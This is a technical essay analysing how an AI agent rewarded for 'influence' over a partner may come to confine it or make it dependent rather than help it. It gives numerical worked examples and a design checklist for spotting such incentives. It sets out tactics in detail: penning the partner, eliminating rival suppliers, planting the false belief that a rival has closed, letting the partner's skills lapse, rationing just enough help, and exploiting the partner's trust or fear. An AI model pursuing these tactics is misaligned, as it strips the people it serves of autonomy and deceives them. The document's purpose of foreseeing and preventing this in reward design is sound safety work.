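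An agent rewarded for influence should herd differently from a sheepdog, whose work is done when the flock is in the pen. A partner with a reliability of 0.95 yields 1.71 bits in the open, 0.83 bits in a corner with only two ways out, and nothing in a dead end with one way out. The agent therefore does best by keeping its partner in the open, where it could still chase the partner in any direction.

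That holds only while the partner keeps running. If the partner learns that the agent never does anything to it, its reliability may drop to 0.5, which lowers the reward to 0.45 bits. An agent that models this learning can gain up to 1.26 bits by making the partner fear it again. (A trusted agent faces the same loss when the partner stops listening, but it can often regain the partner's trust with good advice.) Below a reliability of about 0.64, the one-cell pen gives a higher reward than the chase, so an agent that can do either may switch to penning it in as the partner's fear wears off.

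Some partners don't react to the agent at all. *Contextually Aware Intelligent Control Agents for Heterogeneous Swarms* (2022) describes models that represent them with a repulsion force of zero, so herding them directly yields 0 bits. But the agent may still influence them through others. *Shepherding Heterogeneous Flocks* reports a method in which the shepherd first guides the responsive sheep around an unresponsive one, then moves the whole group, relying on the tendency of sheep to flock. If the responsive sheep flee with reliability 0.95 and the unresponsive one follows them with reliability 0.8, the unresponsive sheep responds indirectly to the agent with reliability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which earns the agent 1.03 bits.

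Herding is possible because members of a group tend to go along with their neighbours, but doing so can reduce their own empowerment. In a simulated flock of 125, Shah and colleagues found that average empowerment fell steadily as the members aligned with each other. When each member acted to preserve its own empowerment instead, the flock split into two streams heading in opposite directions.

*Optimal Control Strategies for Multi-Agent Sheep Herding* summarises an earlier model in which dogs first collect the sheep into a group and then drive it to the target. The dogs often fail when the sheep greatly outnumber them, so a designer who computes the reward for one agent and one partner may overestimate how much the agent could influence a crowd.

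Over several steps, the usual calculation can make the opposite mistake and underestimate the agent's influence, because it fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. A real herding agent watches where its partner goes and adjusts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a person's empowerment so that each action may depend on everything that has happened so far, because the person can see the results while acting. The influence of an agent that can watch its partner should be defined the same way. Otherwise, the designer may conclude that the agent cannot control a skittish partner when the agent only needs a second attempt.

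## Induced dependence

An agent can control where its partner goes without confining or chasing it if the partner has to come to the agent for something it needs. For example, a delivery robot that can recharge only where the agent has left a battery will go wherever the agent leaves one. The same applies to a partner that needs repairs, a password or information that only the agent can provide. The agent chooses whether, when and where to supply what the partner needs, and these choices determine where the partner ends up and in what condition.

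### Power as the other side of dependence

Sociologists analysed this kind of power long before anyone proposed an influence reward. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties, so it means little to call someone powerful without saying over whom. In his account, B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants the things A can provide, and shrinks with how easily B can get them elsewhere. A's power over B equals that dependence:

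power of A over B = dependence of B on A

For example, a home builder who needs a loan depends more on a lender if he badly wants the house, and less if other lenders will take him. Emerson also considers how expensive or difficult an alternative is to use, so a worker depends more on an employer if the other available job requires a long commute than if it is next door. Social psychologists still use the idea. In *On Power and Empowerment*, Pratto (2016) describes one party as having power over another when the second needs things from the first and cannot get them elsewhere.

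Like the influence reward, Emerson's power is a potential, which exists whether or not anyone uses it. But he measures it by the resistance that A could overcome, so it depends on how much B objects. The influence reward ignores objections, so the agent gets the same reward whether its partner hates going to a particular depot or doesn't care.

In Emerson's account, power can also extend beyond the thing supplied. Someone who depends on another person for love and respect, he writes, may let that person draw them into crime. An agent that supplies batteries could similarly require an errand in return for each one. If the partner always complies and the designer's record of the partner's state includes the errand, choosing one of four depots and one of four errands raises the reward from 2 bits to 4.

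### Four depots and a second supplier

Suppose the partner is a delivery robot with work near each of four depots. Every morning the agent puts a battery in one of them, and the partner can see which. A second supplier will deliver a battery to the partner wherever it is. On a random half of mornings, the partner uses the second supplier and picks one of the four depots at random, according to its work. On the other half, it goes to the depot the agent stocked. This example and the later numerical examples do not come from a published source, and their figures follow from the definition of the influence reward.

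The partner follows the agent's choice with reliability 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.45 bits, as in the earlier example with four destinations. After the second supplier closes, the partner can ignore the stocked depot only on the one morning in ten when it has charge to spare. The reliability therefore rises to 0.9 and the reward more than triples, to 1.50 bits, although the agent still puts out one battery a day.

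The partner's own empowerment for a single trip is 2 bits both before and after the change, because the partner has enough charge to reach any of the four depots. But if it now visits an empty depot, it runs out of charge, and the next morning its empowerment is 0.

The agent can also leave all four depots empty. While the second supplier is in business, this gives the agent no extra influence, because the partner orders a battery and goes about its work. Once that supplier has closed, if the agent stocks nothing, the partner stays at home nine mornings in ten to save its charge. This gives the agent a fifth outcome it can bring about, which raises its reward from 1.50 to 1.78 bits even though it never leaves the depots empty.

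### Dependence networks

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs, or agents, pursue their own goals in a shared environment, have worked out how an agent can identify which others it depends on. Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, argued that one agent's dependence on another predicts the other's power to influence it. Sichman, Conte and colleagues (1994), in *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks*, turned the theory into a procedure. Each agent keeps a list of every agent's goals, plans, resources and possible actions, and uses it to check each of its own goals. It is autonomous for a goal if it has a plan it could carry out alone, but if all its plans for that goal include something it can't do, it depends on whoever can do the missing part.

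Lacking one necessary action is enough to make an agent dependent on another that can perform it. *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency* (Sichman and Demazeau, 1995) gives the example of a doctoral student who can obtain and fill in every registration form but needs an advisor's signature. The advisor may also need the student's help with research, which explains why the advisor signs.

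Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, gives a larger example, a laboratory with five researchers. A specialist in telecommunications and a specialist in signal processing each have to review a paper in the other's field, so they can trade reviews. A third researcher wants to publish on multi-agent systems but can't use the typesetting program LaTeX. He depends on colleagues who can, including the two specialists, but they don't need him for anything. Sichman calls this unilateral dependence.

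But three people in the laboratory can do the typesetting, so none of them has much power over him. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) uses the term OR-dependence for cases where any one of several helpers would do. Under the original definition, he still depends on each of them. In *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks*, d'Inverno and Luck (1996) object that a colleague who could help is only a possible source of help, and they reserve real dependence for cases where every plan needs the other's assistance. Their formula checks whether there are other plans but not whether someone else could give the same assistance, while Emerson's account covers both.

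The influence reward depends heavily on the number of other suppliers. Suppose the partner needs a battery every morning and picks an available supplier at random. As before, the agent stocks one of the four depots and the others deliver.

| Other suppliers | Reliability q | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.12 bits |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 2 bits |

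Losing its first rival adds 0.09 bits to the agent's reward, while losing its last adds 1.55. An agent with one remaining competitor therefore has far more reason to get rid of it than an agent with three has to get rid of one. A designer can also remove more than three quarters of the reward for monopoly with a single independent supplier.

One agent can depend on another without either of them noticing. *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) treats dependence as an objective relation, and their 1995 paper identifies cases in which one agent has power over another, possibly without either ever finding out. Suppose the partner doesn't know that three of the four depots are empty and visits one at random. The agent then has no influence over where the partner goes, so a designer who records only the destination computes a reward of 0. But the agent determines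 whether the partner finds a battery there. If the record includes the partner's charge, the reward is 0.81 bits.

### Removing the alternatives

An agent can induce dependence by removing its partner's alternatives, letting the partner's skills lapse, or rationing what it supplies. Removing alternatives is the most conspicuous method, at least when it involves shutting down a rival. Easier methods also work. If the agent makes the second supplier slower or more expensive, so that the partner uses it only one morning in four, the reliability rises to 0.75 and the reward to 1.01 bits. A designer who only counts suppliers would see no change, because the second supplier is still there.

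A false belief can have the same effect. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* describes several ways one agent could make another depend on it. The first agent could take away a resource or skill, make the other believe it lacks one, or make its own competitors seem less able or less willing to help. If the partner wrongly believes that the second supplier has closed, it goes to the agent's depot as often as if the supplier really had closed, and the reward is 1.50 bits either way.

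The same paper includes a strategy in which the agent changes what the partner wants, Emerson's other factor, rather than the partner's alternatives. The agent gives the partner a new goal that the partner can't achieve alone. For example, a person who cycles to work has no use for the agent's batteries, so the reward is 0 bits. If the agent persuades that person to switch to an electric scooter that takes only the agent's batteries, the reward could reach the same 1.50 bits.

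### Letting skills lapse

The partner's alternative to the agent's help is often its own ability, which may fade without practice. Suppose the partner can repair itself half the time when something breaks, and otherwise goes to whichever depot the agent has stocked with parts. The reward is again 0.45 bits. The agent then starts repairing everything before the partner can try. If each week without practice cuts the partner's success rate by a tenth, that rate drops from 50% to below 10% in sixteen weeks, and the reward rises above 1.50 bits.

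The partner has received only good service during those sixteen weeks. No rival has closed and nobody has told the partner anything false, so an auditor has no single action to object to. An agent that let the partner do some of its own repairs would have stayed at 0.45 bits.

An agent can make its partner dependent without a long-term plan. The partner's first week without practice adds about 0.09 bits to the agent's reward, which is enough for a greedy agent to prefer doing the repairs itself, provided that its model of the partner includes forgetting. If the model leaves forgetting out, the agent has no reason to seek the effect, but its reward will still rise each time somebody updates the model with the partner's latest success rate.

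### Supplying just enough

Rationing can keep a partner dependent when a little more of the resource would let it become independent. Suppose a second supplier will deliver to anyone who has registered once at its office, 10 km away. The partner needs enough charge to travel 6 km on a normal day, and the agent decides how much charge to put in each battery.

| Charge supplied each day | What the partner can do | Influence reward |
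|---|---|---|
| None | Stays where its charge ran out | 0 bits |
| 6 km | Works, then needs the agent again | 1.50 bits |
| 10 km or more | Can register with the second supplier | 0.45 bits once registered |

The reward is highest when the agent supplies some charge but less than a full battery. An agent that starved its partner would lose its influence, because a partner that can't move doesn't respond to where the next battery is. An agent that supplied one full battery would lose most of its influence as soon as the partner registered. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady 1.50 bits per step is worth 15.0 discounted bits and a steady 0.45 is worth 4.5. Supplying the full battery would therefore reduce the agent's reward by about 10.5 discounted bits, even though the extra 4 km of charge may take almost nothing to provide.

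An agent can keep its partner dependent by rationing a resource the partner needs. The agent never lets the partner run out, and it will rescue the partner from failure if the supply gets too low, much as a computer-controlled character in one game healed a player it had trapped. A navigation aid that announces each turn but never shows the map rations information in the same way, so its user reaches every destination but is no better able to make the next journey alone.

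The agent can also lose influence by supplying too little. Emerson describes how a weaker party may stop wanting what the stronger one controls, as a child might lose interest in playing with a friend who always dictates the game. If the delivery robot's owner decides the deliveries aren't worth the trouble and sends the robot elsewhere, the agent's influence disappears. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the partner satisfied enough to go on wanting the supply.

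### Dependence in both directions

An assistant usually depends on its user too, for instructions or payment. This might seem to limit the assistant's power, and Emerson expects unequal relations to move towards balance, which he says can happen in four ways. The weaker party can reduce its own dependence by wanting less from the stronger one or by finding other sources. It can also make the stronger party want more from the relation, typically by giving it status, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives, as workers do when they form a union.

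Only the first two reduce an influence reward. The other two give the partner more power over the agent but leave the agent's power over the partner unchanged. Emerson says that balance doesn't cancel power, because each side may still exert profound control over the other. In his example, two children have only each other to play with until a third moves in and befriends one of them. The befriended child then begins to get his way more often because he depends less on his old playmate, who depends on him as much as before. An influence reward for the befriended child would therefore be the same before and after the newcomer arrived.

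### Reliance that the partner chose

Almost any useful help creates some reliance. People who buy bread can forget how to bake it, but the baker isn't confining them. If a designer counted all reliance against an agent, they would have to reject almost any useful assistant.

Some reliance is a preference. d'Inverno and Luck note that an agent that can carry out a plan alone may still involve others because it is lazy, sharing the work is more efficient, or it wants to spread the responsibility. In the depot example, a partner might go to the agent's depot nine times in ten because the coffee is better there, even though the second supplier is open. This partner yields 1.50 bits, the same as one with nowhere else to go, but it can stop using the depot whenever it likes.

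Asking the partner whether it minds won't reliably distinguish the two. Emerson describes "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less. The weaker party remains dependent and exposed to new demands. A partner that has come to prefer the only depot it can use may sincerely report that it is content.

A better test compares what the partner could do if the help stopped with what it could do before the help began. The table applies this test to four partners by counting the places each could reach within a week. The figures in brackets are each partner's own empowerment, in bits.

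| Partner | Before the help | With the help | If the help stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the agent for convenience | 4 places (2 bits) | 8 places (3 bits) | 4 places (2 bits) |
| Cannot walk, and the agent carries it | 1 place (0 bits) | 8 places (3 bits) | 1 place (0 bits) |
| Has learnt from the agent to manage alone | 4 places (2 bits) | 8 places (3 bits) | 8 places (3 bits) |
| Has lost its other supplier to the agent | 4 places (2 bits) | 8 places (3 bits) | 1 place (0 bits) |

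All four partners look the same while the help lasts. If it stopped, the partner that cannot walk and the partner that lost its supplier would lose the most places, but the partner that cannot walk would be no worse off than when it started. Only the partner that lost its supplier would end up with less than it had before, and the difference of 2 bits measures the dependence that the agent induced. The partner that learnt to manage alone would end up with more than it had before, which fits the view in *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) that acting within a group limits an agent's autonomy but can also provide resources and even increase it.

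A lapsed skill may come back, so a partner that looks helpless after a week without the agent may be managing well after two months. The designer should therefore try more than one horizon. The partner's surroundings may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the second supplier went bankrupt for such reasons, the partner is worse off than before, but the agent didn't cause it. The agent still benefits, though, and now has a reason to keep a new supplier out. Where the model allows it, the designer should compare how the partner fares after losing the agent with how it would have fared if the agent had never been there.

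False beliefs can hide the loss completely. A partner that wrongly thinks its other supplier has closed could still use that supplier, so a calculation based on all the partner's available options shows no loss. The loss would appear only if someone withdrew the help and watched what the partner actually did.

An agent that rations its help can also pass the test. If the partner was already stranded when the agent found it, it could reach one place before the help and could still reach one place if the help stopped, just like the partner that cannot walk. The test finds no induced loss, even if the agent could have made the partner independent on the first day with a single full battery. To detect rationing, the designer must also compare against what the partner could do if the agent had given the most useful help possible with similar resources.

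## Judging which environments favour control over help

The same reward can lead an agent to confine its partner in one environment and advise it in another. A designer can often estimate which will happen before training, by computing the reward the agent would get with a free partner and with one it controls. The calculations in this section follow from the definition of the influence reward and are not from a published source.

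### A procedure for the comparison

1. List every way the agent could restrain the partner, and everything the partner needs that the agent could supply or withhold.
2. Write down the measured state, the horizon and the model of the partner that the agent will actually use.
3. Compute the influence reward with the partner free, allowing the agent its best use of every signal it can send.
4. For each item on the list, compute the reward again with the partner held or dependent. Include whatever control the agent would keep, because a partner welded into a pen is worth 0 bits.
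5. Multiply each result by the weight on the influence reward, subtract what the arrangement costs the agent, and add any change in the other terms of its reward.
6. Compare the totals. If a restraint comes out ahead, repeat the calculation with other horizons and other assumptions about the partner, to see what the result depends on.

The first step is to list the ways one agent could restrain another, and it is easy to miss some because few of them look like an enclosure. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built small grid worlds in which an assistant helps one simulated user while a bystander pursues its own goal. Depending on the version, the assistant can push boxes, pull them, move any box from a distance, or freeze the bystander for three steps. A designer would list all of these, along with the assistant's own body if it can block a doorway,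 and the option of leaving a box where it already traps someone.

Suppose a partner can go to any of the four corners of a yard. The agent can point to a corner, and the partner follows with reliability q, as in the earlier example with four destinations. The agent can also shut the partner in a pen on wheels and push it to either of two corners. The partner ends up wherever the pen does, so confining the partner is worth 1 bit. Pointing is worth more only if q is above about 0.75.

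The threshold can be checked with a function that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use to bound how uncertain an observer can be about a person's goal:

f(x) = h(x) + x · log₂(N − 1)

Here h(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x, and N is the number of possibilities. If x is the chance that the partner misses the indicated corner, the reward for guidance to four corners is 2 − f(x), which equals 1 bit when x is 0.189. Since x = 3(1 − q)/4, the exact threshold is q = 0.748.

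The threshold falls as the partner gets more places to go:

| Destinations open to the partner | Reliability at which guidance matches a two-place pen |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.45 |

Guidance can never do better than the pen when there are only two destinations, but with sixteen it does better even if the partner ignores the agent about half the time. Making the pen movable favours confinement. If the agent could wheel the pen to three of the four corners, holding the partner would be worth 1.58 bits, and the threshold for guidance to do better would rise to 0.92. If the pen could reach all four corners, guidance could at best equal it.

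Leaving one option off the list can change the prediction when reliability is near the threshold. Letting the agent also open the pen, so that the partner wanders to a random corner, raises the reward from 1 to 1.09 bits and the threshold to 0.78. A designer who measured a reliability of 0.76 and left out this option would wrongly expect guidance to earn the higher reward.

### How far ahead the agent looks

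The effect of a signal fades over time, while a wall usually keeps its effect. Suppose the agent points once and the partner follows with reliability 0.9 one step later. At each further step, that reliability is multiplied by 0.9 because the partner gets distracted or finds something better to do.

| Horizon | Reliability of a single nudge | Guidance | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.90 | 1.50 bits | 1 bit |
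| 2 steps | 0.81 | 1.18 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 steps | 0.73 | 0.95 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 steps | 0.59 | 0.62 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.23 bits | 1 bit |

After three steps the nudge is below the threshold. If the agent can point again at every step, guidance stays at 1.50 bits because the last signal is always recent. The designer should therefore check whether the agent can repeat its signal before concluding that a long horizon favours the pen.

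A long horizon can also favour the pen by giving the agent time to use it. If the wheels take four steps to unlock, an agent with a three-step horizon sees no way to affect where the held partner ends up, so the pen is worth 0 bits and the agent prefers guidance. But when recapturing a free partner took five steps, an agent that looked only three steps ahead preferred to keep it in the pen, so short horizons aren't safe in general. Whether a longer horizon favours the pen or guidance depends on which is slower, applying the restraint or getting the partner back.

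Horizons tend to be short because the computation grows quickly as they lengthen. Yang and colleagues used three steps in all their experiments, and Shah and colleagues used 1.3 seconds for their linked pendulums. Salge and Polani call the horizon the central free parameter of the calculation. They point out that a robot would need a far longer one to take account of measures that restrict people now and benefit them later, such as environmental laws. The designer can at least repeat the comparison by hand at a longer horizon than the agent could compute, to check whether a result is an artefact of the short horizon.

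Influence can fade with distance as well as time. In the simulated flock of 125, Shah and colleagues measured how strongly one member's steering affected the later state of another. The average effect between members up to 1.76 units apart was about 700 times the average effect in the next distance band. Their agents sought control over their own headings and had no influence reward. But an agent rewarded for influence in such an environment would have good reason to keep its partner close, and confining the partner would do that more dependably than inviting it to stay.

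### What restraint costs

Bits have to be converted into reward before they can be compared with costs. Take a partner with reliability 0.5, which is worth 0.45 bits free and 1 bit in the wheeled pen. At a weight of 0.5 on the influence reward, the difference comes to

0.5 × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.27 reward per step

Confining the partner increases the agent's total reward if the extra reward for influence exceeds the agent's losses from holding it there. Those losses might come from energy use, wear, or time taken from another task that earns reward. The partner's own losses count only if the designer has included them in the agent's reward.

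A one-off penalty deters some agents and not others. Suppose building the pen reduces the agent's reward by 2 and keeping it reduces reward by 0.05 per step, which leaves a net gain of about 0.22 per step. A greedy agent compares 0.22 with 2 and doesn't build. An agent that plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.9 values the same gain at 2.2 if the gain starts immediately, so it builds. With a discount factor of 0.8, the gain is worth only 1.1, and the agent doesn't build. A large building penalty is therefore weak protection against a patient agent, because the agent incurs it once and benefits at every step.

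The same conversion applies to supply. An agent that stocks one of four depots gains 1.55 bits when its last rival closes, which at a weight of 0.5 is worth 0.77 reward per step. Getting rid of the first of three rivals is worth only about 0.04. If undercutting a rival costs the agent 0.1 per step, three rivals are enough to make it not worth starting, but one or two are not. (With two rivals, removing one is worth 0.12.)

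Other terms in a coupled reward can discourage or encourage control. The dungeon companion's reward has a weight of 0.5 on the partner's empowerment and 0.3 on influence. Putting a free partner into the wheeled pen would reduce the partner's empowerment from 2 bits to 0, which would lower the companion's reward by 1.0, while the gain from influence would raise it by 0.16. The hostile character's reward has the opposite sign on the player's empowerment, so the same loss would have raised it by 1.0. The influence term rarely determines whether an agent favours control or help when another term measures the partner's freedom directly and has a substantial weight.

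### What counts as the partner's state

Even in a fixed environment, the result depends on what the designer chooses to measure. Suppose the agent can make sixteen gestures that the partner can tell apart. If the partner's state includes everything it sees, the gestures are worth log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Complete control over which of eight cells the partner occupies is worth at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An agent measured this way can get more reward by gesturing than by controlling its partner's position, even if the partner ignores the gestures.

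Measuring the partner's next action gives a third result, because only effects on the partner's decisions count. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden et al., 2020) also uses this measure. The table compares the options for a partner that ignores the gestures, follows guidance to four corners half the time, and keeps trying to walk whether or not it is in a pen.

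| What the designer measures | Sixteen gestures | Guidance, q = 0.5 | Wheeled pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the partner sees | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| The partner's position | 0 bits | 0.45 bits | 1 bit |
| The partner's next action | 0 bits | 0.45 bits | 0 bits |

Guidance earns 2 bits in the first row because the agent's partner sees which corner the agent points to, whether or not the partner goes there. This assumes the signal is still in view when the state is measured.

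Although waving injures nobody, the agent in the first row still has a reason to confine its partner, because confinement would hold the partner's attention. The gestures affect the partner only when it is looking. If it faces the agent only half the time and sees none of the gestures otherwise, the 4 bits drop to 2. Keeping the partner in a room where it can't avoid seeing the agent would restore the lost 2 bits, which are worth a full unit of reward per step at a weight of 0.5.

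The problem gets worse the more of the world the partner can sense. Salge and Polani observe that if a person and a robot could both sense the whole environment, the person's influence on the robot's sensors would equal the person's own empowerment. The same holds with the roles reversed, so an agent whose partner senses everything could earn its influence reward by rearranging boxes in another building. They warn that simulations often give all agents access to the whole state of the world because that is easy to program, and that the designer then has to restrict the sensors deliberately.

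The third row still gives the agent an incentive to make the partner dependent, although it looks best for the partner because the pen earns no reward there. A partner that needs the agent's battery decides to go to the agent's depot, and that decision counts towards the reward, so the reward still rises when the last rival depot closes.

### Bottlenecks, exits and rivals

The designer can find the places where an agent could confine its partner by blocking each door or passage in turn and listing the states the partner can still reach within the horizon. Yang and colleagues similarly define a closure as harmful if it leaves the bystander able to reach only some of the states it could have reached with the passage open, and lowers its long-run empowerment by at least a fixed amount. If the closure also raises the user's long-run empowerment, an assistant rewarded for helping the user has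 a reason to choose it.

An influence reward makes more bottlenecks matter, because it rewards the agent for being able to close a passage. For example, two rooms of four cells each might be joined by one door, with the partner in the left-hand room. If the door is open, the partner is equally likely to end up in any of the eight cells. If it is shut, the partner is equally likely to end up in any of the four on the left. This is the same channel as the four-cell pen, so controlling the door gives the agent 0.32 bits of influence. Lockable rooms, such as the kitchen and the cupboard, work the same way.

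A second door that the agent cannot close lowers the reward. If it is just as convenient as the first, the reward falls to 0 because the partner's position no longer depends on what the agent does. If the partner finds the second door only half the time that the first is shut, the reward is about 0.05 bits, less than a sixth of the original. If the agent can shut both doors at once, the second door changes nothing. It is therefore more useful to count the exits that the agent cannot block and the partner can reach within the horizon than to count every exit on a floor plan. An exit that is five steps further away doesn't lower the reward of an agent that looks three steps ahead.

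Rival suppliers protect a partner from dependence in the same way that exits protect it from confinement. In the battery example, one independent supplier cut the agent's reward from 2 bits to 0.45. Two shops that buy all their batteries from the agent are not independent, because the agent can cut off both at once, just as one key can lock two doors that share the same lock.

### Partners that resist or keep away

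So far the pen has always held its partner. Suppose instead that the partner sometimes breaks out and goes to one of the four corners at random. If it breaks out one time in five, the wheeled pen is worth 0.62 bits. If it breaks out about one time in three, the pen is worth 0.45 bits, no more than guiding a free partner with reliability 0.5. Holding a struggling partner also tends to take more effort, so resistance favours help for both reasons.

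In Shah and colleagues' work on linked pendulums, a much stronger pendulum tended to hold the weaker one back. This gives some physical support for the idea that a large difference in strength favours control over help. The result shows that one agent may be able to dominate another, but not whether an influence reward would make it try. For a designer, the practical question is how much stronger the agent is than its partner, since a robot arm that could overpower a child might not overpower a forklift.

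Resistance also has the unwelcome effect of giving the agent a reason to strengthen the pen, if it can. A pen that never fails gives the agent 0.38 bits more reward than one that fails one time in five. The designer should include such improvements in the first step of the procedure.

Avoidance is harder to judge because it depends on what has already happened. The agent can herd a partner that runs from it in a predictable direction, so that partner's fear is worth a great deal, but a partner that stays out of range is worth little. Suppose the partner trusts the agent and follows its guidance with reliability 0.8. Guidance is then worth 1.15 bits, compared with 1 bit for the pen. Early in training, while trying out actions roughly at random, the agent accidentally shuts the partner in. The partner now keeps its distance whenever it is free, and its reliability outside the pen drops to 0.4.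 This reduces the value of guidance to 0.29 bits, so the same environment now favours control over help.

A designer should therefore do the calculation twice, once for a partner that the agent has never restrained and once for a partner that it has. If the two answers differ, a single episode of restraint could lead the agent to keep restraining its partner. An agent that plans ahead may avoid the first episode if its model predicts the loss of trust, but a greedy agent lacks this protection. There is little experimental evidence on this question. Yang and colleagues used bystanders with fixed policies and left partners that adapt to repeated disempowerment for future work.

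### An agent that treats its partner as random

Some designers assume that the partner picks every available action with equal probability, because they have no better model. If the model also ignores the agent's signals, the calculation uses a reliability of 0, whatever the partner's real reliability. If the partner actually follows signals nine times in ten, guidance should be worth 1.50 bits, but the agent computes 0. The wheeled pen is still worth 1 bit because it works just as well on a partner that moves at random, so the agent chooses the pen.

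Under this assumption, the score counts only physical influence. In the dungeon games that Salge and Polani describe, the companion had to be near the player to affect it directly, by blocking or shooting it. The influence reward kept the companion close by giving it credit for these abilities.

Modelling the partner as acting at random also makes it look dangerous. In one of the simulations by Guckelsberger and colleagues, the player could shoot an arrow that would kill the companion. The model gave that action the same probability as any other, so the companion always avoided the player's line of fire. The researchers reduced this avoidance by adding a "trust" assumption, under which the player would never take an action that destroyed all of the companion's empowerment. Salge and colleagues likewise found that agents seeking their own empowerment avoid unpredictable neighbours. Those agents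 could only move away, but an agent that could take the player's bow or lock the player up would have the same reason to do so.

The effect may be different when the reward is for helping somebody else. Yang and colleagues found that their assistant disempowered bystanders in fewer layouts when it maximised the user's empowerment than when it pursued the user's inferred goal, at least when it could freeze bystanders. They calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, although it actually planned a route to its goal. They suggest that the assistant gained little by stopping the bystander's movements because it had already allowed for them. They did not test this explanation, and their assistant was not rewarded for influencing the bystander.

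An agent acts on the model it has, so the second step of the procedure should use that model even if the designer knows it is wrong. Repeating the calculation with a better model then shows whether the environment itself favours control or only appears to under the agent's model. In the example above, the better model reverses the answer, and improving the model would be easier than rebuilding the yard.

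### When help wins

An agent is most likely to help its partner rather than control it when the agent knows what the partner wants, the partner trusts the agent's signals, there are many exits, and restraining the partner takes a lot of effort. These conditions also support each other.

Knowing the partner's goals matters because it lets the agent earn trust. Suppose the partner wants to reach a different corner each day and follows the agent as often as the agent's recent advice has been right. An agent that has no idea which corner the partner wants is right a quarter of the time, and its guidance ends up being worth 0.12 bits. If the agent is right 95% of the time, its guidance is worth 1.71 bits. The agent has to be right about three-quarters of the time to do better than the wheeled pen.

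Helping becomes more rewarding relative to confinement when the partner finds out whether advice was good only after following it, because an adviser with a good record then has full influence. If the partner can recognise bad advice beforehand, like the driver who could see that a parking bay was taken, the agent has less influence through advice, and confinement becomes relatively more rewarding. Late discovery doesn't rule out deception, because the agent loses trust only after misleading the partner, and a greedy agent may not foresee that loss.

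An agent whose reward includes its partner's empowerment is also more likely to help when progress gives the partner more options. Guckelsberger and colleagues expect their companion to behave sensibly in any game where getting closer to a goal increases the player's options and influence. They think this is true of most games, since players collect items, weapons and units as they progress. It is less true of activities that end in commitment or rest. A partner that wants to go to bed will have few options once there, so an agent that protects the partner's options may get in the way.

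Even in favourable conditions, a count of options is an imperfect substitute for what the partner wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random states in which every possible outcome was also a possible goal, so no option was worthless. They ranked the states by the partner's empowerment and again by a score that rises with how reliably the partner could attain each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Adding outcomes that nobody wants can make the disagreement much worse, as the board of useless switches did. If the designer knows the partner's goals, it is better to record only the differences between states that affect those goals.

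To see how the conditions combine, suppose a partner has eight destinations and a reliability of 0.9, influence has a weight of 0.5, and operating a pen reduces reward by 0.2 per step. Guidance then yields 1.16 reward per step and the two-place pen yields 0.30. If the reliability falls to 0.5, guidance yields 0.39, which is still more than the pen. If the number of destinations also falls to four, guidance yields 0.23 and the pen yields more. Without the penalty for operating it, the pen would have yielded more as soon as the reliability fell. An environment with several of these protections can lose one and still favour guidance, so it is worth calculating which ones it could lose before the pen yields more.

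The table lists the features in roughly the order they come up in the procedure. The figures are for the worked examples and will differ elsewhere, but the direction of each effect should be the same where the mechanism is the same.

| Feature of the environment or the calculation | Favours | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Partner follows signals reliably | Help | Guidance to four places beats a two-place pen above q of about 0.75 |
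| Partner has many places to go | Help | With eight places the threshold falls to 0.57 |
| Agent can hold the partner in several places | Control | With three places the threshold rises to 0.92 |
| Signals fade before the measured step | Control | A single nudge drops below the threshold after three steps |
| Restraint takes longer to use than the horizon | Help | The pen is worth 0 bits |
| Recapture takes longer than the horizon | Control | A partner at large is worth 0 bits |
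| Restraint is costly | Help | The pen stops paying at about 0.27 reward per step |
| Measured state includes all the partner sees | Display, and holding the partner's attention | Sixteen gestures give 4 bits, position among eight cells at most 3 |
| Measured state is the partner's next action | Help, though dependence still pays | The pen is worth 0 bits |
| Agent controls the only door | Control | 0.32 bits for one door between two rooms |
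| Partner has an equally good exit the agent cannot close | Help | The door is worth 0 bits |
| Agent has one rival supplier left and can remove it | Control | Removal is worth 0.77 reward per step |
| Partner can break out | Help, unless the agent can strengthen the pen | Breaking out one time in three cancels the advantage over guidance at q = 0.5 |
| Partner keeps away after being held | Control, once the agent has held it | Guidance falls from 1.15 bits to 0.29 |
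| Agent models the partner as random | Control | Guidance is worth 0 bits whatever the true reliability |
| Agent knows the partner's goals, and the partner judges it by results | Help | Advice has to be right about three times in four |

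## What experiments have shown

In the worked examples, an agent with an influence reward often does better by confining or supplying its partner than by helping it. Experiments support parts of this, but none of the studies here tests it directly, because none runs an agent on the influence reward alone. In the early game characters, the influence reward was one of three terms. In later cooperative tasks, researchers added a measure of influence to the task reward. The most recent study, by Yang and colleagues, measures an assistant's effect on a bystander and uses no influence reward. Before drawing conclusions about confinement from any of these results, a designer needs to know which part of the reward produced the behaviour and whether the agent could have restrained anyone.

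### A companion in a dungeon

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton built a game companion that could walk, shoot or wait, alongside a player who had to get past enemies to reach a goal. The companion looked two moves ahead. Its reward gave a weight of 0.5 to the player's empowerment, 0.2 to the companion's own empowerment and 0.3 to its influence on the player. They found these weights by trial and error and described the companion's behaviour in a few hand-built scenes, but did not count outcomes over many games.

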